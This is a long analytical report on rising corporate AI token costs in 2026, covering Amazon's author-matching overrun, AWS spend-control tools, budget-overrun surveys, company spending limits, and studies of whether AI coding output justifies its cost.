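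Agents sometimes went over budget even when they knew the limit. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) tested agents on StableToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks to which it added prices. Telling agents about costs in their instructions helped them complete more tasks, but GPT-4.1 mini still went over budget on 32.8% of tasks. The study also tested INTENT, a method that plans an agent's purchases as it works. It completed the most tasks and stayed strictly within budget, but added a moderate amount of running time.

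Agents could also warn people when a task is becoming too expensive. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to estimate, at each step, the least and the most they would still need to spend, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between general ability and budget awareness. Training improved the skill, so newer agents may be better at it.

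None of this would have helped much if Amazon's author-matching job was a fixed program that made one call per listing. The model would have seen only one listing at a time, so it could not have detected that the program had already sent the same one a hundred times.

### Which AWS tools stop spending

Most of AWS's cost tools report spending without stopping it. KodeKloud, a training company, compares an AWS budget to "a smoke alarm rather than a sprinkler". The table lists the main tools for a customer using Claude on Bedrock and shows whether each was available before the Financial Times published its story on 30 July 2026.

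| Tool | What it does | Available before 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer | Reports spending | Yes |
| Cost breakdown by user or role | Reports spending | From April |
| Cost Anomaly Detection | Sends alerts | Not for Claude |
| AWS Budgets | Sends alerts | Yes |
| Bedrock quotas | Limit the rate of calls and tokens | Yes |
| Spend limits | Pause a whole project | No |
| Bedrock Gateway | Can block further calls | No |

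Customers could add their own enforcement to AWS Budgets. AWS's *COST02-BP05 Implement cost controls* (2022) recommends setting up notifications first, then policies that restrict what people can use. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* combines budget alerts with a small program that stops Bedrock use at the cap. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Tokenomics at scale* describes real-time enforcement that Jamf, a software company, built for its own use of Bedrock. These are real caps, but customers have to build them, and a cap that relies on budget data can act only when that data arrives.

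Quotas stop excess calls immediately, but they limit the rate of calls rather than total spending. At $0.0135 a call, a quota of 100 calls a minute would still allow about $292,000 in five months. Bedrock applies quotas to each account, model and region, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, so they don't distinguish between teams. A quota high enough for a whole department may be far too high to contain one faulty job.

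AWS announced spend limits in September 2026 and has so far released them to a limited number of customers. When a project reaches its monthly limit, AWS pauses it and stops all its resources. If the customer then does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. AWS designed the feature mainly for experiments and learning, and recommends it for live systems only if a brief pause is acceptable.

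These limits are awkward to use on a job that is already overspending. AWS sets the minimum limit at $20 or a conservative estimate of the project's spending that month, whichever is higher. The estimate accounts for what the project has spent and what is still running, so a faulty job can raise the minimum. To set a lower limit, the customer first has to find the problem some other way and stop some of the running resources.

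Bedrock Gateway, announced on 1 December, is much closer to what a project like Amazon's needed. Companies can set a dollar budget for each user, group or application. AWS chief executive Matt Garman said the gateway enforces these budgets "before a request ever gets to the model", as quoted in Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* (2026). Companies can see spending within minutes and choose between an alert and an automatic stop. For customers of AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, the gateway also estimates the cost of each agent and session. It is only in a restricted preview, according to EconoTimes, and there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

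### The charge that Amazon "sells the fix"

The Next Web said that batch pricing, caching, prompt routing and cheaper models "would have caught" Amazon's overspending. These tools could have made the calls much less expensive, but they would not have detected the overspending or stopped any calls.

The charge is more convincing if it refers to budgets and homemade caps, which AWS had been recommending to customers for years. AWS released its ready-made controls for stopping Bedrock spending only after the overruns became public. Even where AWS offered a tool, the author-matching team may not have switched it on, and it may not have suited the job. A batch discount, for example, is little use to an agent that needs each answer before it can continue.

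The team didn't need a special product to cap its spending. Claude's responses include the number of tokens used, so a program can multiply that number by the price, keep a running total and stop when it reaches a set amount. A competent engineer can add this in an hour or two. Several copies of the program running at once without a shared total could together exceed the limit, but it would still have caught an overrun of this size. If the project had no such limit, that is a better criticism of Amazon than the irony of what AWS sells.

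### Amazon's planned guardrails

Amazon's engineers seem to have reached a similar conclusion, since the guardrails they were planning would reportedly cap a project's spending. TechSpot describes the guardrails more broadly, as automated controls on how AI systems are used.

No later account describes how the guardrails work, whether they are running or what happens when a project reaches its limit. Bedrock Gateway has the features the engineers reportedly wanted, and Amazon may have drawn on its own experience when building it. However, Garman presented it as a response to customers who had paused AI projects because they were unsure of the cost, and nobody has reported that Amazon's own teams use it.

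According to OODA Loop, the guardrails were for "future projects", so they would not stop overspending on existing ones. Amazon took five months to notice the overspending on author matching, so other overspending could have been going unnoticed when the engineers spoke in July.

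## Whether Amazon's cases are typical

Amazon's complaint about cherry-picking is a good statistical objection, because three chosen failures can't show how often AI projects overrun. But calling the failures "isolated" is also a claim about frequency, and it depends on how many such projects Amazon ran. Three overruns would be one in ten if it ran 30 and one in a thousand if it ran 3,000.

### What would test the claim

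Amazon could test its claim by listing the budget, spending and result of every internal project that pays for calls to a model.

Calculating the share of projects that went over budget would require knowing the total number of projects and comparing spending with the budget on each one. Amazon's largest known overrun was unknown for five months, so a list of known overruns made during that time would have omitted it.

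Judging how much the overruns matter would require the budgets for all of Amazon's projects. If Amazon had 300 projects, each with the $187,500 budget implied for author matching, it planned to spend about $56 million, and the combined excess of $2.3 million is 4% of that. With 30 such projects, the excess is 41% of planned spending.

Results matter because a project that costs twice its budget may still be well worth the money. Money spent on a project that produces nothing is wasted, even if the project stays within budget.

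Amazon could estimate how common overruns are from a random sample of its AI projects. If it checked 60 and found no overruns, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its AI projects go over budget. If 5% did, a random 60 would include none of them only 4.6% of the time. A fair test would also sample ordinary software projects, which go over budget too. If they did so as often and by as much as AI projects, AI would be a poor explanation for the overruns.

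Evidence from other companies can show whether the conditions behind Amazon's overruns, such as missing spending controls and costs that are hard to predict, are common, but it can't supply any of these numbers. If those conditions are common, Amazon is less likely to have had only three bad projects. This evidence is also skewed towards bad news, because a company that keeps to its AI budget rarely makes headlines.

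### What the surveys add

In a survey by WitnessAI, which sells AI security software, 68% of US companies had at least some AI projects over budget in the past year, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*. That figure could be this high even if overruns were rare, because companies run many projects. If each project had an independent 5% chance of going over budget, a company with 22 projects would have a 68% chance of at least one overrun. A third of respondents said that overruns happen "mostly or always", which is better evidence of how common overruns are.

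Other surveys had similar results. More than half of businesses reported significantly higher AI costs than they expected (Cawley, 2026, *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs*). The software company Cloudera found that 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned AI plans this year because of token costs (Kelly, 2026, *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*), which could mean anything from cancelling a project to switching to a cheaper model. EY (2026) found that a majority of senior leaders were reconsidering their approach because of token costs. The overall pattern is believable, but the exact percentages deserve little weight, because Cloudera and EY both sell products or advice to companies with high AI costs, and surveys record what managers say about their bills rather than the bills themselves.

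Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) reports that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their AI use if costs passed the approved limit. At the author-matching project's average of $12,000 a day, a five-day wait would cost $60,000, nearly a third of its budget. Weak spending controls are evidently not unique to Amazon, but the survey finding concerns delays after someone notices the overspending, which at Amazon went unnoticed for five months.

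### Three kinds of overspending

Much of the coverage of AI bills doesn't distinguish between problems that need different remedies. A faulty job, such as a program stuck in a loop, runs up charges that nobody intended. Unforecast demand occurs when people do work the company wants done, but more of it than the budget allowed for. Tokenmaxxing is use that nobody needs, as when Amazon employees competed on KiroRank.

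Fixing a faulty job saves money without losing anything useful, and getting rid of a leaderboard removes one reason for tokenmaxxing. Unexpected demand is harder to deal with, because the company has to find more money, do the same work for less money, or do less of it.

A bill doesn't show which problem caused it, and a single session can involve more than one. Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, told Lichtenberg that he spent $1,000 on tokens in one weekend of coding. He had set his account to add another $1,000 automatically whenever it ran out, so the balance didn't act as a hard cap. Jenkins wanted the software he was building, but said some of the money went on the agent's mistakes and on directions he had never meant to take.

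Amazon's engineers blamed deployment mistakes and missing controls, which suggests that the jobs were faulty. The best-known cases at other companies mostly involve demand that the companies didn't forecast. These cases show that AI budgets are easy to get wrong, but they aren't examples of the problem with author matching.

### From subscriptions to billing by use

Unexpected demand became much more expensive in 2026 because AI companies changed how they charge. Anthropic and OpenAI moved some services from flat subscriptions to per-token billing, according to the Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’*, published in June.

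Suppose a company pays $100 a month for each of its 1,000 employees to use an AI tool. Its monthly bill is $100,000 however much they use it. The company then switches to paying by the token, and 900 employees use $30 worth each while the other 100 use $2,000 worth each. The bill more than doubles, to $227,000, even though nine employees in ten cost less than before. Under the subscription, the provider bore the cost of heavy users, and the company had little reason to find out who they were.

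Some products combine a licence fee with usage charges. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which carries out multi-step office tasks, requires a licence starting at $30 a month and charges for usage on top, according to 张's article *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* on a Chinese financial news site.

Employees at Workato, a software company with a staff of 1,300, took up AI agents enthusiastically in the summer of 2025. When Anthropic moved the company to token-based pricing in May 2026, spending rose sevenfold on the first day, chief information officer Carter Busse told the Financial Times. Employees are unlikely to have done seven times as much work that day, so nearly all of the increase must have come from the pricing change.

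Busse concluded that AI companies had been subsidising Workato's use. If that day was typical, the old arrangement had cost about a seventh of the token price. But a provider's token price can be well above its own costs, so the subsidy was probably smaller than the jump suggests. Busse chose not to restrict access. Instead, he used his twice-weekly AI training sessions to teach ways to save money, such as using Anthropic's older and cheaper models by default.

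This change mostly affects tools that employees use directly, because companies that build a model into their own programs have generally paid by the token all along.

### Uber, Walmart and other companies

Uber used up its entire 2026 AI budget by April. If it had planned to spend evenly over the year, it was spending at about three times the planned rate and would have finished the year roughly 200% over budget. That overrun is smaller than author matching's 860%, but it applies to a whole company's budget. The Financial Times describes the budget as covering all of Uber's AI spending, while 张 and Lichtenberg say it was for coding.

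Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI tool, so someone who uses three tools can spend up to $4,500. The limit probably affects only the heaviest users, since Microsoft found that some of its engineers were using $500 to $2,000 worth of tokens a month in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Walmart capped the number of tokens employees can use on its internal AI agent. Its technology chief, Suresh Kumar, said use of Code Puppy, a tool that writes software from plain descriptions, had "really skyrocketed". The tool was popular, and Walmart wanted people to think harder about which jobs needed it. Kumar didn't describe a malfunction or a contest between employees.

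Cisco's product chief, Jeetu Patel, told the Financial Times that engineers wanted more tokens and that the company had to find a way to pay for them. He also said that each employee might have 10, 100 or even 1,000 agents, all of which keep working. A budget based on the number of employees would then be useless.

*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T began limiting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and that Meta started to rein in spending on Anthropic's models and other AI tools. Meta's spending was probably partly tokenmaxxing, since it had its own leaderboard for AI use, which it also abandoned.

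404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* draws on emails, chat messages and screenshots of dashboards from half a dozen companies, including Adobe, Atlassian and Amazon. Some had cut off access to certain models, and Adobe was ending unlimited access to Claude. In at least one case, AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month. At that rate, a company spends the full cost of Amazon's failed project every three or four days. Internal documents are better evidence than surveys because employees wrote them to run the business, though leakers tend to pass on the more dramatic ones.

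Not every company reacted this way. An engineering leader at Databricks, a data software company, said in June that it did not cap its engineers' AI budgets, and admitted that tokenmaxxing continued there as a result. Box, which sells online file storage, had never had a leaderboard. 张 reported that its chief executive, Aaron Levie, said this had kept the company from rewarding the wrong behaviour.

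#### The $500 million month

The largest figure in circulation is one of the least reliable. In June, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) mentioned an unnamed company that had reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in a single month. Fortune repeated the story in July, again without naming the company. In August, Lichtenberg wrote in another Fortune article that the company was Amazon.

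Lichtenberg gave no source for naming Amazon. If the name is right, Amazon spent in one month more than 200 times the combined excess of its three known overruns, and "small" would be a poor description of its problem. But a writer could easily have confused two stories about Amazon, Claude and missing limits. The claim shouldn't count against Amazon until someone explains where the name came from.

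### Whether the spending pays

A large AI bill is a problem mainly if the company gets too little for it. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said that spending on tokens was becoming "harder to justify". He found it very hard to connect usage figures with, for example, 25% more useful features for customers. He was saying that Uber couldn't see what it had gained from AI, not that AI had failed. Two large studies of programmers help explain why the gains are so hard to see.

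#### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main code. The company did not limit the engineers' use of tokens.

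*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for trends across the company.

Output slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer a month. AI caused only part of the increase. The study's main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Most of that gain came gradually, as developers became more experienced with the tools.

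Between July 2025 and April 2026, average monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests rose by a factor of 1.7. The tool's cost per pull request therefore rose from roughly $1.60 to $19.

The spending could still be worthwhile if the extra work is as useful as the rest. If AI raised output by 46%, it accounted for about 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests, at about $61 each. For a developer who costs the company $15,000 a month, an invented but plausible figure, the $856 spent on AI would add less than 6% to that cost in return for 46% more output.

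It is unclear whether the work was as useful. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes later reversed stayed flat. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Automated reviews filled much of the gap. Reviewers' extra time costs money that doesn't appear on the AI bill, and problems that hurried reviewers miss may not show up until after the study.

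The size of the gain is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The average effect of adoption was 42% in the study's basic model but only about 14% and 18% under two stricter methods, and neither of the lower estimates was clearly distinguishable from zero. According to He and colleagues, the stricter methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so they treat their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

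#### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work closer to the point where it reaches customers. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared how their output changed.

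The table shows the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

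A company would think AI had transformed its business if it counted lines of code, but would see a 30% improvement if it counted releases. That improvement is substantial, but it could be hard to separate from the effects of other changes in the same period. Macdonald's difficulty is very similar.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the work that people still do. Someone has to review the code, decide what belongs in a release and check that the parts work together. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage that gives equal weight to code and human effort:

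output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1. If code rises to 2.8 and effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. A company in this position gets almost nothing from buying more tokens until it also speeds up the human work.

The researchers also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need more time to find them.

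The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, such as Amazon's auditing tools. Neither study has much evidence on author matching, which was probably not mainly a coding job. For work like that, a company would need to compare the cost of a correct match with its value to the shop.

#### Heavy use at OpenAI

The strongest case for high spending comes from OpenAI, which sells tokens. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. At the median rate, 36 researchers would use $1.8 million in a month of 21 working days. Amazon's author-matching project took five months to spend that much, so the size of its bill alone doesn't show that anything went wrong.

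OpenAI also reported that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computing jobs that produce new models, but 25% for writing the code that runs models for customers.

These success rates affect the cost of each completed task. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, a completed task costs 1.3 times as much as a single attempt when the success rate is 79%, 2.2 times as much when it is 46%, and four times as much when it is 25%. The same agent could therefore cost one team much more per completed task than another team at the same company.

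Doubling the success rate in seven months is a real gain, but most companies can't match OpenAI's budget. OpenAI runs its own models and doesn't pay list prices for them. It also hopes that faster research will lead to better models, which may be worth far more to it than faster bug fixes are to Uber. Because OpenAI sells AI, it has an interest in showing that heavy use pays off.

### Cheaper models, larger bills

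Companies can keep using AI heavily and still spend less if cheaper models meet their needs. In July 2026, less than three weeks before the engineers' presentation, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, said in an interview that customers worried about their bills were moving to cheaper open-source models. He said a company doesn't need "the biggest, highest-end model" to solve its problem. Nolan (2026) reported the interview in *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs*.

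A company can usually download such a model for free but must pay for the computers that run it. Amazon rents out those computers, so it can earn money whether customers stay with Anthropic's models or leave. Vogels gave no figures, but data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, partly supports him. Chinese models, which are often open and cheap, overtook American ones there in tokens used in 2026, according to the Financial Times. However, OpenRouter's customers may be more willing to switch models than large companies are.

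Closed models have become cheaper too. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. An 80% cut lowers a customer's bill only if the customer uses less than five times as many tokens as before. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. At that pace, use grows fivefold in about ten weeks, enough to cancel out an 80% cut.

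Few companies grow that fast, but bills were still rising in late 2026. In September, McKinsey consultants told Fortune why savings per token were not reaching companies' profits (Estrada, 2026, *McKinsey*). Two months later, Daly (2026), in *Why AI Spending Is Soaring*, still attributed rising corporate AI spending to billing by use. Cawley reported unexpectedly high costs that same week, with the summary "Token costs down, AI bills up".

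Companies were also still adding limits. *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200 in October, but the report comes from a minor news site and needs better confirmation. The same month, a leaked memo showed that the consultancy Accenture was centrally funding $29 of Claude use per person a month and charging anything above that to project budgets. Accenture denied that this was a firm limit, according to *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026).

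The table converts these amounts to monthly figures, assuming 21 working days a month. It mixes limits with actual use, so it gives only a rough idea of the range. Landymore cites the $7,500 figure from an index by Ramp, a company that handles business expenses.

| Group | Per person per month | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture staff | $29 | Central funding, with projects paying the rest |
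| Developers studied by He and colleagues | $856 | Average Claude Code spending in April 2026 |
| Uber staff | $1,500 | Limit for each tool |
| Some Apple engineers | about $4,200 | Reported allowance after the cut |
| Companies that spend most in Ramp's index | about $7,500 | Average spending per employee |
| OpenAI researchers | about $50,000 | Median use at list prices |

With a range this wide, spending per person is a poor guide to whether a company is overspending. Apple's engineers could spend nearly three times Uber's limit for a single tool even after their allowance fell by a third. Author matching doesn't fit in the table, because its bill would have had little to do with the number of staff.
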